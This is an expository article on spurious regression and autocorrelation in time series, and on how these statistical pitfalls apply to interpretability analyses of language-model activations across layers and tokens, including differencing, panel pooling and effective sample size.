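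Spurious regression requires both series to be persistent. If φ* is 0, Kendall's formula gives a variance of 1/n whatever the value of φ. Granger and colleagues regressed random walks on independent noise, and noise on random walks, and found false relationships only about 5 per cent of the time. The persistence can be short, though. When each value of both series was the sum of the latest six shocks, about a third of their regressions showed a false relationship.

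### Distance and rank correlations

Two papers from November 2026 prove that three popular alternatives to Pearson correlation also fail on random walks. These alternatives are meant to be more general or more robust than Pearson correlation, which detects only straight-line relationships and can be dominated by a few extreme values.

Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, studied distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1. The calculation takes the distance between the values at every pair of time points in each series, centres these distances, and measures how well the two sets agree. When observations are independent of one another, distance correlation approaches zero as the sample grows only if the variables have no relationship, linear or nonlinear.

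Zhu and Xie proved that the distance correlation between two unrelated random walks approaches a random value strictly between 0 and 1 as the walks get longer, and that this value has a positive probability of falling in any interval within that range. They also simulated 2,000 pairs at each of several lengths. The mean distance correlation was 0.510 at 50 steps and still 0.500 at 5,000 steps, where 90 per cent of the values lay between 0.215 and 0.844. Between the individual steps of the same walks, the mean fell from 0.244 to 0.025.

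A permutation test might seem to offer a way out because it needs no formula for the standard error. The researcher shuffles the order of one series many times and recalculates the measure each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the original. Zhu and Xie prove that this test also fails, and the argument is short. Let T be the squared distance covariance, which is the agreement between the centred distances before scaling, and let A and B be the average distances between values in the two series. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the score is exactly

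AB / (n − 1).

The shuffled scores can't be negative, so the share of them that reach T is at most their average divided by T. The p-value is therefore at most AB / ((n − 1)T). For unrelated random walks, T stays roughly proportional to AB as n grows, so this bound shrinks to zero. When the series are long enough, the test almost always rejects independence at any fixed significance level.

In 300 simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, the permutation test at the 5 per cent level found a relationship in 94 per cent of pairs at 100 steps and in all of them at 500 and 2,000. When applied to the steps themselves, it found a false relationship about 5 per cent of the time, as expected. The test fails on the walks because shuffling destroys their slow drift, so it compares the original with series that are no longer random walks. The proof covers only unrestricted shuffling, not methods that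 preserve persistence.

The companion paper, *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026), examined Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations. Spearman's replaces each value by its rank, while Kendall's checks, for every pair of time points, whether both series moved in the same direction. For long unrelated walks, the variance of Spearman's correlation approaches 0.222 and that of Kendall's 0.108, compared with 0.241 for Pearson's. Kendall's variance is also less than half of Spearman's when the observations are independent, so relative to that benchmark Kendall's is no safer than Spearman's for random walks.

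At 2,000 steps, the standard tests count a Spearman correlation above 0.044 or a Kendall correlation above 0.029 as significant. Xie and Zhu found that these tests gave false positives for about 94 per cent of pairs of unrelated walks. Reducing that rate to 5 per cent required thresholds of 0.813 and 0.597. The corrected tests still miss some real relationships. In one of Xie and Zhu's examples, each step of the second walk is an exact function of the corresponding step of the first (its square, shifted and rescaled), but the corrected tests detect this relationship no more often than they report one between unrelated walks.

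### McCallum's objection

McCallum (2010), in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, argues that spurious regressions should rarely mislead competent researchers. In his simulations of unrelated random walks, the Durbin–Watson statistic was below 1 in 99.5 per cent of regressions with 50 observations and in all of those with 100 or more. Anyone with basic training would notice a value this low and re-estimate the relationship with a model of the errors.

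The standard repair assumes that each error is a multiple ρ of the previous error plus a new shock, and estimates ρ along with the slope. This is close to regressing y(t) − ρy(t−1) on x(t) − ρx(t−1). When ρ is near 1, as it is for unrelated random walks, that amounts almost to a regression on changes. McCallum ran 10,000 simulations for each length of series, testing at the 5 per cent level:

| Unrelated series | Observations | False findings, ordinary regression | False findings, errors modelled |
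|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 50 | 67.0% | 8.8% |
| Random walks | 1,000 | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Stationary, φ = 0.8 | 50 | 33.9% | 6.5% |
| Stationary, φ = 0.8 | 1,000 | 35.8% | 5.2% |

This is strong evidence that the false significance comes from ignoring autocorrelated errors, and that researchers can remove most of it while still using levels. The original regression still has the same high R², which doesn't show whether the two series are related. The correction also depends on someone inspecting the residuals in time order, which a researcher who reports only R² may never do.

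The choice of correction also matters. Granger and colleagues kept the ordinary slope but replaced its standard error with one that allows for autocorrelation. With 10,000 observations, this cut the rate of false findings from 31 to 8 per cent for stationary series with φ = 0.75, but only from 98 to 93 per cent for random walks. They regarded corrections of the kind McCallum later tested as inefficient patchwork, and preferred to add past values of the target, and possibly of the predictor, to the regression.

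McCallum concedes that his simple error model isn't always enough. He tested series whose changes partly reverse from one step to the next, as happens when noise sits on top of a random walk. With the simple model, the rate of false findings was still 16.6 per cent with 50 observations and 13.2 per cent with 1,000. Adding a term for the previous shock lowered these rates to 13.5 and 5.1 per cent, so the fuller model needs a fairly long series to work. McCallum also assumes that the researcher has included the right variables and time lags, and he acknowledges he hasn't shown that autocorrelated residuals will be present as a warning sign whenever a false relationship can appear.

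## Which activation analyses the theory of spurious regression covers

Whether an analysis of activations risks spurious regression depends on what the researcher counts as one observation. Activations form a grid, with one state for every token at every layer. Suppose that two entries of the state are running totals of unrelated updates over the layers, and that a researcher has 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. At layer 20, the correlation between the two entries across tokens will be close to zero, with a standard error of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Across the layers of a single token, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.5, because each entry is a random walk through depth.

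Researchers use this grid in four main ways:

| One observation | Typical analysis | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| An independent token | Predict layer 11 from layer 10 across many texts | A real relationship that is mostly copying |
| One layer of one token | Compare two entries of a token's state over 80 layers | Spurious regression |
| One position in a document | Relate activations to some quantity, token by token | Far fewer independent observations than tokens |
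| One layer, averaged over tokens | Correlate two curves that both run over depth | Two trends correlate whatever their causes |

### Independent tokens at a fixed pair of layers

Yom Din and colleagues took only one token from each sentence, so the tokens are independent and the usual significance test is sound. The relationship is also real, since the later state contains the earlier one. Its true slope is close to one, whereas the true slope in Granger and Newbold's simulations was zero.

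More tokens therefore make the estimate more accurate. If copying gives an R² of 0.99, a million tokens will give an estimate of 0.99 with a tiny margin of error, and using a standard error that allows for autocorrelation won't change that estimate. Nothing here needs correcting for spurious regression. The remaining risk is reading the fit as evidence about what the layer computes, an error of interpretation that no significance test can detect.

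### One token followed through the layers

The theory of spurious regression applies when someone follows one token through the network and compares two series, neither of which contains the other, such as two entries of the token's state or its positions along two directions of interest. Both series are running totals, so the usual test will often find a relationship even when the two are unrelated.

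Depth differs from a textbook random walk, however, because the theorems describe series that grow ever longer, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually between about 30 and 100 in large models. The usual test can still mislead with so few layers, since Yule found the problem in running totals of only ten values. Having few layers also makes the problem harder to correct. McCallum's method of modelling the errors still gave too many false findings with 50 observations, and a 32-layer model provides even fewer.

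The updates also differ from the independent, identically distributed shocks that the theory assumes. If they grow with depth, as they seem to in the Gemma model described earlier, the last layers can dominate the series' variance. Each layer has its own weights, so a relationship between two entries in layers 1 to 20 may not continue in layers 21 to 40. Each update also depends on the current state, and neighbouring updates partly cancel each other. Granger and Newbold's critical value of 11.2 for t is therefore not a reliable threshold for activations. A researcher would need a threshold based on how the particular model's updates behave.

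### What pooling many tokens repairs

An obvious remedy is to follow thousands of tokens through the layers and fit a single slope to all of them. Economists call such data a panel, which consists of many units, such as countries or firms, each observed at many times. Here the units are tokens and the times are layers.

Kao (1996), in *Spurious Regression and Residual-Based Tests for Cointegration in Panel Data*, analysed a regression on N units, each with two unrelated random walks of T steps. The regression gives each unit its own constant but fits a single slope to all of them. Some units have an accidental positive slope and others a negative one, so these cancel, and the pooled slope shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√N. Pooling also removes the spurious fit, because R² goes to zero as N grows. From Kao's formulas, R² averages about 0.4/N, or 0.0004 with 1,000 tokens as the units,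 compared with the 0.24 expected for a single pair of long walks.

Adding units does not remove the false significance. The usual standard error treats all N × T values as independent observations, so it is too small by a factor that grows with √T. Kao proved that the t-statistic has a standard deviation of about √(0.4T), however many units there are. In his simulations, adding units had little effect on the t-statistic, and the usual 5 per cent test falsely found a relationship in 57 per cent of runs with 30 units and 30 steps, and in 66 per cent with 50 of each. His formula predicts both figures almost exactly, and it gives 73 per cent for an 80-layer network.

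Because the tokens are independent, a researcher can count each token as one observation by fitting a slope to each token separately and calculating the standard error from how much these slopes vary.

Pooling can also reveal a real relationship that no single token would show. *Linear Regression Limit Theory for Nonstationary Panel Data* (Phillips and Moon, 1999) showed that a panel can have a long-run average relationship even when the two series are not cointegrated within any one unit. In Kao's version of the model, the pooled R² converges to the square of the long-run correlation between the changes in the two series. For example, if the updates to two entries have a correlation of 0.3, the pooled R² between the entries approaches 0.09. Under these conditions, a pooled regression on states measures how their updates are related.

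Phillips and Moon derived their results for panels in which both the number of units and the number of steps grow. Accidental slopes cancel even if only the number of units grows, so they also cancel in a 32-layer network.

### When tokens share a trend

The cancellation also requires units to be independent of one another, which Kao called a "pretty strong" assumption. Tokens in a transformer do not meet it because they all pass through the same weights. If layer 20 tends to raise a certain entry, that entry rises for most tokens.

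The damage this does depends on which series share a trend. *Asymptotics for Panel Models with Common Shocks* (Kao, Trapani and Urga, 2012) studies panels in which every unit has the same predictor, a single random walk. If the units' errors are at most weakly related, the pooled slope still approaches the true value as the number of units grows, even with few time steps, although its distribution is no longer normal. With a fixed number of units, longer series don't bring the slope closer to the true value. *Spurious Regression in Non-Stationary Panel Time Series with Cross-Unit Cointegration* (Urbain and Westerlund, 2008) also finds that the pooled estimate has its usual normal distribution only if the units share no random walks.

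If the predictor and the outcome each follow a trend common to all tokens, pooling tokens does not remove the spurious correlation. Suppose that the shared trend accounts for half of each entry's variance over depth, that the two trends have a chance correlation of 0.9, and that everything else is unrelated. As the number of tokens grows, the pooled correlation approaches 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and R² approaches 0.20. Even ten million tokens would not lower these limits, because all tokens share the same pair of random walks, and adding more only makes the estimate of that pair more precise.

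Subtracting the average over all tokens at each layer removes a path that every token follows equally, but not one that some tokens follow more strongly than others, such as growth that affects long states more than short ones. A regression across tokens at a fixed pair of layers already avoids the simple form of this problem, because R² compares each token with the average at that layer.

### Two curves over depth

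Many papers average a measurement over thousands of tokens at each layer, plot it against depth, and compare it with another curve. Averaging removes the differences between individual tokens and leaves the trend they share. Using more tokens shrinks the error bars on each point but doesn't add points, because each layer gives only one.

Two curves that rise with depth will correlate even if neither is a random walk. If a linear trend accounts for a fraction a of the variance in one curve and a fraction b in the other, and the remaining variation is uncorrelated, the correlation between the curves is √(ab). When both fractions are 0.8, the correlation is 0.8. In a 26-layer model, any correlation above 0.39 is significant under the usual test.

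Cagnetta and Acevedo, for example, asked whether activations stay similar along a text because features stay active for several tokens. For each layer, they calculated the total autocorrelation of the activations and the average persistence (the number of consecutive tokens on which a feature is active) of the 1,000 most active features. Across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, the two measures had a correlation of 0.86, which rose to 0.94 after they subtracted each passage's average state. Across five models and two collections of text, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.96.

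Both measures rise roughly steadily with depth in all five models, so trends alone could produce correlations of this size. Cagnetta and Acevedo did not remove the trend over depth. They did rule out that persistence rises only because features are active more often, by shuffling the tokens within each passage, which leaves each feature active equally often but destroys the order. In the real order, average persistence in Gemma 2 2B grew from 1.1 tokens at the bottom to 1.8, while in shuffled passages it stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. This is good evidence that persistence increases with depth, but it doesn't show that the increase causes the rise in autocorrelation.

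Their intervention tests the cause more directly. In a late layer of each model, they deleted a persistent feature from every token but the last in a stretch where it was active, then measured how similar the earlier tokens were to the last one. Similarity fell by 3 to 13 per cent. Deleting a feature that was active at the start of the stretch but did not persist changed similarity by at most 0.7 per cent. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since in Gemma 2 9B the persistent features typically accounted for about four times as much of the state's squared length as the others. The result covers only one layer per model, so it supports a link between persistence and autocorrelation within a layer but can't show that persistence explains the shape of the curve over depth.

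### Successive positions in one document

Along a text, activations behave more like the stationary series of the previous section, whose correlations fade with distance. The equivalent number of independent observations, called the effective sample size, then follows from Kendall's formula. For T tokens and two unrelated series whose neighbouring values have correlations φ and φ*, it is

T × (1 − φφ*) / (1 + φφ*).

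With T = 1,000 and both lag-one autocorrelations at 0.95, φφ* is 0.9025 and the effective sample size is 1,000 × 0.0975 / 1.9025, or about 51. A correlation between the two series must then exceed about 0.28 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with 0.06 for 1,000 independent tokens. The R² expected by chance is still only about 0.02.

The formula assumes that autocorrelation shrinks by the same proportion at every step. More generally, if ρ(k) and ρ*(k) are the autocorrelations of the two series k tokens apart, the effective sample size of a long series is

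T / (1 + 2 × the sum of ρ(k)ρ*(k) over all distances k).

As before, the loss is small if either series changes quickly. Whether a word is a noun, for example, varies from token to token, so the loss is small even when the activation changes slowly. But the language of the document stays the same throughout, so a single document provides no evidence about how activations vary with language.

Measured persistence along the text varies greatly. To estimate autocorrelation, Cagnetta and Acevedo took 500 passages each from Wikipedia and The Pile, a mixed corpus, and compared the last token of each passage with the token a given distance earlier. Using only one pair per passage at each distance avoids counting overlapping pairs as independent evidence. The autocorrelation faded within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, but in the deepest the passage's average state kept it above zero at every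 distance measured. They clipped extreme values before measuring to limit the influence of a few huge entries, but repeating the measurement on Gemma 2 9B without clipping gave nearly the same curves.

Some of this persistence can come from the architecture alone. Cagnetta and Acevedo also examined a five-layer transformer on artificial sentences of 32 tokens. Before training, its autocorrelation was the same at every distance and rose from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.066 in the fourth. Untrained attention averages over all earlier tokens almost equally, so any two positions share much of their input. Training replaced this uniform component with correlations that followed the structure of the sentences.

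Within one layer, some directions persist much longer than others. An exploratory experiment measured this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. A direction's timescale was the distance at which its autocorrelation within a document fell below a fixed threshold. Nine in ten random directions had timescales of no more than one token, as did nine in ten of the directions along which states vary most. Among 256 directions chosen for their persistence, nine in ten had timescales of no more than 17 tokens, and shuffling the tokens reduced that limit to 1. About 31 directions accounted for most of the unusually long timescales, and the slowest had a timescale of 492 tokens, nearly half a document.

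A single effective sample size therefore cannot describe a whole layer. If the autocorrelation of each of two directions decays by a constant proportion per token and takes 17 tokens to fall to 0.37, then 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. If it takes one token, they are equivalent to about 760. Researchers looking for a topic, a style or anything else that lasts through a document are most likely to select the directions whose autocorrelation decays slowly.

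Pooling documents helps, but an offset shared by all the tokens of a document still reduces the effective sample size. Suppose that differences between documents account for a share m of the variance in one series and m* in the other, and that tokens are otherwise independent. With T tokens per document, the total number of tokens has to be divided by

1 + (T − 1) × m × m*.

For 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, with both shares at 0.2, the million tokens are equivalent to about 24,000 independent tokens. If the second series is a label that never changes within a document, m* is 1 and they are equivalent to only about 5,000.

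### Energy in forecasts of a mass–spring system

*Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether language models represent physical quantities, shows how much this can matter. The researchers simulated three masses joined by springs and gave their positions to Qwen3-14B as text. After a history of 32 to 512 time steps, the model forecast the third mass's position for 32 more steps, given the true positions of the other two at each step. Its forecasts improved with longer histories.

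Song and colleagues then looked for entries of the state that tracked energy. At each forecast step, they recorded the state just before the model wrote the third position. They pooled 20 trajectories with successful forecasts and, separately, 20 with failed ones, giving 640 pairs of state and energy in each group. For several layers, they correlated each of the state's 5,120 entries with the system's total energy and other quantities, and reported the 30 highest correlations. Total energy correlated substantially with entries at every layer they examined, while random numbers of a similar size did not. They concluded that the model forms representations aligned with energy.

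The system has no friction, so total energy is constant within a trajectory, and the 640 pairs in each group contain only 20 different energies. With T = 32 and m* = 1 in the formula for documents, the 640 pairs are equivalent to about 39 independent pairs if half of an entry's variance lies between trajectories, and to 20 if all of it does.

Choosing the top 30 of 5,120 entries makes this problem worse. If no entry is related to energy and values are roughly normal, about 30 entries would have a correlation above 0.11 by chance with 640 independent pairs. That threshold rises to 0.42 if half of the entries' variance lies between trajectories, and to 0.59 if the entries are constant within each trajectory. "Substantial" correlations could therefore appear for any quantity that differs between trajectories and stays fixed within them.

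The random numbers are a suitable control only if they are persistent too. Song and colleagues matched them to the scale of the energies but do not say whether they drew one number per trajectory or a new one at every step. Numbers drawn anew at every step have no persistence, so their highest correlations would be near 0.11, however slowly the activations changed. We would then expect the low baseline that Song and colleagues found. They report no other control that keeps energy constant within a trajectory while breaking its link to the activations.

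The correlations also became stronger with longer histories, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the representation develops gradually. However, a longer history might also make the state more stable from one forecast step to the next. More of the state's variance would then lie between trajectories, and chance correlations with total energy would be stronger.

The model could also have inferred total energy only in part, because Song and colleagues drew the masses and spring constants at random and gave it only positions. Doubling all the masses and all the spring constants doubles the energy but leaves the motion unchanged.

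Their results for kinetic energy, potential energy and the difference between the two (the Lagrangian) are less prone to this problem because these quantities change within a trajectory. But they change smoothly, so neighbouring steps are not independent. They also oscillate along with the positions in the prompt, so an entry that only responds to those positions could still correlate with these quantities.

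Song and colleagues also compared successful forecasts with failed ones. Correlations with these three quantities were higher when the forecast succeeded, though the difference was smaller for total energy. Most failed forecasts had collapsed to a nearly constant value. Because the model takes its earlier forecasts as input, its input also differed in those runs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison depends on this one type of failure.

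Their strongest evidence that the model uses these entries comes from gradients, which estimate how much a small change in an entry would alter the probability of the digits the model writes. In the middle layers, entries with higher correlations with energy tended to have more influence on successful forecasts. This pattern was almost absent for failed forecasts and for entries that correlated with the third mass's position. This suggests that the energy-correlated entries matter for the forecast, but they may matter because they carry amplitude, frequency or something else that differs between trajectories. Song and colleagues did not test this by changing the energy information in the state and observing the effect on the forecast.

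A better control would randomly reassign the 20 energies among the 20 trajectories, keeping the energy constant over each trajectory's 32 steps, and select the top 30 entries again after each reassignment. This would preserve the persistence of both series and the effect of searching through 5,120 entries. Using more trajectories would also help, and Song and colleagues had already generated 500.

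## Differencing: predicting the update instead of the state

When a layer's output contains its input, a natural remedy is to subtract the input before scoring the fit. Differencing means replacing each value in a series with its change from the previous value, but researchers use the word for two operations. They may subtract the present state from the target alone, which changes only the score, or use changes as both target and predictor, which changes which relationships the regression can detect.

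### The same errors on a different scale

Suppose a linear map predicts the next state as A h(l) + c. Because h(l+1) = h(l) + update(l), its error can be written in two ways:

h(l+1) − A h(l) − c = update(l) − (A − I) h(l) − c,

where I is the identity matrix. Every map A for the state therefore has a partner, A − I, for the update, and the two make identical errors on every token. Least squares picks matching partners, so fitting the update does not produce a better model. Only the denominator of R² changes, from the variance of the next state to the variance of the update. If the update has a share q of the next state's variance, then

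R² on the update = 1 − (1 − R² on the state) / q.

With q = 0.01, the conversion is:

| R² on the state | R² on the update |
|---|---|
| 0.980 | −1.00 |
| 0.990 | 0.00 |
| 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 |

The small increase from 0.990 to 0.995 is the difference between explaining none of the update and explaining half of it. A map that scores 0.980 does worse than adding the average update to every state. The formula works for a single entry or for pooled R², but not for an equal-weighted average over entries, because q differs between entries.

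The two matrices also look different. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it preserves. *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes that adding the identity shifts every eigenvalue by 1, while singular values, which measure stretching in general, don't shift by a simple rule. If the eigenvalues of A run from 0.95 to 1.05, A seems to do almost nothing. Those of A − I run from −0.05 to 0.05, so it is easier to see that the layer weakens some directions and strengthens others.

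The equivalence holds only if the matrix is unrestricted. Penalizing large entries of A pulls the prediction towards the mean, whereas penalizing large entries of A − I pulls it towards copying. Limiting the rank has a similar effect, since a low-rank A cannot copy the whole state but a low-rank A − I can leave most of it unchanged.

### Growth and return to the average

A positive R² on the update can still reflect something very simple, such as growth of the state. In the earlier example, where a layer adds a tenth of the state plus noise with a hundredth of the state's variance, growth alone accounts for half of the update's variance.

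Regression to the mean along a text has the same effect. Suppose successive values are independent, each with variance 1. The present value doesn't help predict the next one, so R² for the next value is 0. But the change has variance 2, and half of that comes from the present value, which is subtracted to get the change. The present value therefore predicts the change with an R² of 1/2. More generally, if neighbouring values have correlation φ and the variance is constant, this R² is (1 − φ)/2.

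The effect may be large in Carson and Reisizadeh's data (*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, 2025). They recorded the final-layer state after each sentence of a model's written reasoning, giving about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions, and wrote their regression in terms of the change, with A − I as the matrix. A single linear map predicted the next state with an R² of 0.51. In their comparison of model variants, a fuller model that switches between four linear rules reached 0.74, and a variant that only copied the state and added one of four constant offsets reached 0.35.

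Relative to the copying variant, the linear map removes a quarter of the squared error and the full model removes 60 per cent. Some of that gain is possible without a detailed rule. If we ignore the offsets, copying's score of 0.35 implies a correlation of about 0.68 between successive states, and shrinking every state towards the mean by that factor would score about 0.46. Carson and Reisizadeh also discarded transitions with small changes, which copying predicts best, so 0.35 probably understates how persistent the states are.

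### Regressing one update on the previous one

Regressing each update on the previous one tests whether it continues or reverses that update. This is a poor test of what a layer computes, because a layer receives the whole state, not just the previous update. Suppose a layer's update is an exact rotation of the state, and the previous update makes up 1 per cent of the state's variance and is uncorrelated with the rest. Regressing the layer's update on the state gives an R² of 1, but regressing it on the previous update gives 0.01, even though the layer is linear.

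Patrawala and colleagues report an average cosine of −0.2 between neighbouring updates in real models. This implies that a fixed multiple of one update would account for only about 4 per cent of the next update's squared length. Multiplying by a full matrix instead could account for more.

Whether the state continues along its recent path can be an interesting question in itself. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) fits a straight line to the states of the preceding words, typically three, extends it by one word and measures the distance to the actual state. With three words, the prediction error equals the latest change minus a weighted average of the two changes before it, with weights of one third on the more recent and two thirds on the older, so any constant offset in the states cancels out. A big change produces a big error whatever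 its direction, so the size of the change is an important control when relating the error to human reading.

### Transcoders

Through depth, the update is a vector that the network actually computes, so researchers can record it and try to reproduce it. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates one MLP block. From the block's input it computes a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token, and adds up an output vector for each active feature. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains the transcoder TC to minimise

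‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the features' absolute activations).

The first term is the squared error on what the block writes. If the target were instead the residual stream after that write, a transcoder could score well by copying its input.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests individual transcoder features by changing a feature's activation and adding the resulting difference to the MLP's output while the model runs. It also describes cross-layer transcoders, whose features jointly predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLP blocks.

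A low error on the update is better evidence about a block than a high R² on the state, but it doesn't show that the transcoder has found a simpler description. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", meaning units the block already had. An MLP transcoder also leaves out the attention block's share of the update.

### Studies that compare levels with changes

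Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, tested whether changes along a text show logical structure that the states themselves hide. They had GPT-5 generate 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps and restate them across 20 topics and four languages, which gave 2,430 texts. For each step, they averaged the final-layer states over its tokens. They then compared texts by these averages (position) and by the differences between consecutive averages (velocity). The average cosines for Qwen3 0.6B were:

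| What the texts share | Position | Velocity | Position, steps shuffled | Velocity, steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Differencing removes the large offset that texts in one language share. Zhou and colleagues computed curvature from the circle through three consecutive points. The correlation in curvature was 0.53 between texts with the same logic, compared with 0.11 between texts on the same topic and 0.13 between texts in the same language.

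They conclude that logic governs velocity. Another explanation is that texts built from the same template have similar kinds of sentence at the same step, such as a conditional at step five. Shuffling the steps destroys both that alignment and the logic, so the control can't separate the two explanations. Even with the logic held fixed, the velocity cosine is only 0.17, which leaves most of each change unexplained.

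The evidence on detecting wrong answers is more mixed. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, trained a small recurrent network to judge whether an answer was correct from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at every token and layer. One version received the states and another the updates. This table gives their average accuracy, in per cent, on datasets not used in training:

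| Trained on | Linear classifier, one layer | All states | All updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 83.6 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 69.9 | 76.8 |

Classifiers trained on updates do clearly better than those trained on states in one case, worse in another and equally well in the third. For toxic language, updates gave better results on an unfamiliar dataset in three of four models, by at most 2.2 points, while states gave better results on the familiar dataset in all four. Damirchi and colleagues argue that differencing removes the effects of wording that misleads the classifier. But adding the updates to the starting state recovers every later state, so both classifiers receive almost the same information. The comparison mostly shows which form is easier for this kind of classifier to learn from.

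*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues for using both the state and the update. On ARC-Challenge, a linear classifier on one layer's state picked the right answer for 68.6 per cent of questions, compared with 62.2 per cent for the update-based method of Damirchi and colleagues. A regression also recovered more of the answer's wording from the state (R² of 0.086) than from updates (0.007), but this isn't purely a comparison of states and updates because the update figure comes from the recurrent network's compressed summary. Adding two restricted descriptions of the state to the updates raised accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks from 63.2 to 75.2 per cent, which a wider network given only updates did not match.

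Changes between layers and between tokens can also carry different information. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that, in a reasoning model, changes between tokens separated correct from incorrect answers over a broad range of layers, while changes between layers did so only at a few depths.

The largest gap in fit between levels and changes comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The axis is the direction from a model's average state while playing other characters to its average state as the default assistant. In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues used a numerical summary of each user message to predict the next response's position on this axis and its shift from the previous response. The R² was 0.53 to 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the shift. They conclude that position depends mostly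 on the latest message rather than on the previous position.

The low second score is compatible with that conclusion. Suppose the message accounts for 65 per cent of the variance in position, the rest is independent noise at each turn, and the message's contribution has a correlation of 0.56 between consecutive turns. The message alone then explains 10 per cent of the variance in the shift. Adding the previous position as a predictor raises this to 72 per cent, because the shift is measured from that position.

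Another explanation is that messages mainly indicate the kind of conversation. Coding conversations stayed near the assistant end throughout, while therapy-like ones drifted away, so the topic alone would predict position fairly well. Adding the previous position to the regression and comparing turns within the same conversation would help distinguish these explanations.

### Noise, over-differencing and normalisation

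Subtraction adds noise. If a state has variance 100, its update has variance 1, and each recorded state has independent measurement noise of variance 0.5, the noise is negligible in the state. But the difference between two recorded states has noise of variance 1, which equals the variance of the update, so no predictor could exceed an R² of 0.5 on the update.

The same input and weights give nearly the same activations each time, so there is little measurement noise, but rounding can matter. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart, so saving states in this format can erase an update of 1 to an entry of 1,000. Recording the block's output directly avoids this problem.

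The change from one token to the next is not a block output that can be recorded, so it must be computed by subtraction, which can create patterns of its own. If successive values are independent, neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.5, because they share one value with opposite signs. Regressing each change on the previous one then gives an R² of 0.25, and the apparent tendency to reverse comes entirely from the subtraction. Granger and Newbold recommended differencing highly autocorrelated series, but warned that it does not always solve the problem and suggested building models with both levels and changes.

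Normalisation can also make the difference between successive states unequal to what a block writes. Suppose a BERT-like model rescales every state to length 5. If the state is (3, 4) and the block writes (3, 4), the sum is (6, 8), which is rescaled to (3, 4). The difference between the states is zero, even though the block wrote a vector of length 5.

Most current models leave the stream unscaled, but normalising states before subtracting them creates a similar problem. If a layer adds (0, 10) to (10, 0), the normalised state goes from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), and the first entry seems to fall although the layer wrote nothing to it. It is safer to take the target from the raw stream and the predictor from the input the block receives. The transcoders in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) use the MLP's normalised input as their predictor.

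### Long-run relations

Economists have a further objection to differencing, which concerns cointegrated series, those that share a random walk. Let x be a random walk, and let y close a fifth of the gap between them at each step:

change in y = 0.2 × (x − y) + shock.

If x is 10 and y is 5, we should expect y to rise by 1. A model that takes only the latest changes as input can't use these values, so if neither series moved at the last step, it predicts no change.

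*Cointegrated Regressors* (2026) gives the general equation, called the error-correction form:

change in h = αβᵀ × (previous h) + shock.

β picks out the combinations of entries that keep returning to a fixed level, such as x − y, and α contains what *An Automated Approach Towards Sparse Single-Equation Cointegration Modelling* (2018) calls the adjustment rates. The matrix αβᵀ corresponds to A − I in the regression of an update on a state. Subtracting the present state from only the target therefore keeps the long-run relation, because the level is still a predictor, whereas using changes on both sides discards it. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) adds that a model built only on changes may still forecast short-run movements well, so a good short-run score does not show that levels are irrelevant.

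A transformer layer that deletes old content behaves like an error-correction term. If it removes half of the state's component in some direction, its update in that direction is −0.5 times the level. If that content was written ten layers earlier, the previous update may contain none of it. The analogy is imperfect because economists usually assume the same α and β at every step, while each layer has its own weights. Fitting each layer separately, across many tokens, avoids that assumption.

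### When carrying is part of the mechanism

The most serious objection to looking only at updates is that a network may write information in an early layer, keep it unchanged for many layers and then use it. The layers in between don't update that information, but the network's answer depends on it staying there.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues found a likely case in Llama-3-70B-Instruct (*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025). They gave the model short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. One story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. In a second story with different drinks, the correct answer is tea, which comes first. They ran the model on the first story but replaced its state at the final token with the state from the second story.

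Doing this after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so the state already contained the drink itself. Doing it at any layer from 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which was wrong for both questions. At those layers, the state evidently contained a pointer to the drink mentioned first, and later layers used it to look up that drink in the story being read. The effect was consistent over 80 pairs of stories.

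The pointer thus affected the answer wherever they intervened across 19 layers. If those layers carried it unchanged, A − I would be zero in the pointer's direction, and a study of the updates at layer 45 would find nothing there. The experiment does not show whether the pointer stayed in one direction, because a layer could also have moved it to another, which would appear in the updates. Testing whether the direction found at layer 34 still controls the answer at layer 52 would help distinguish these cases.

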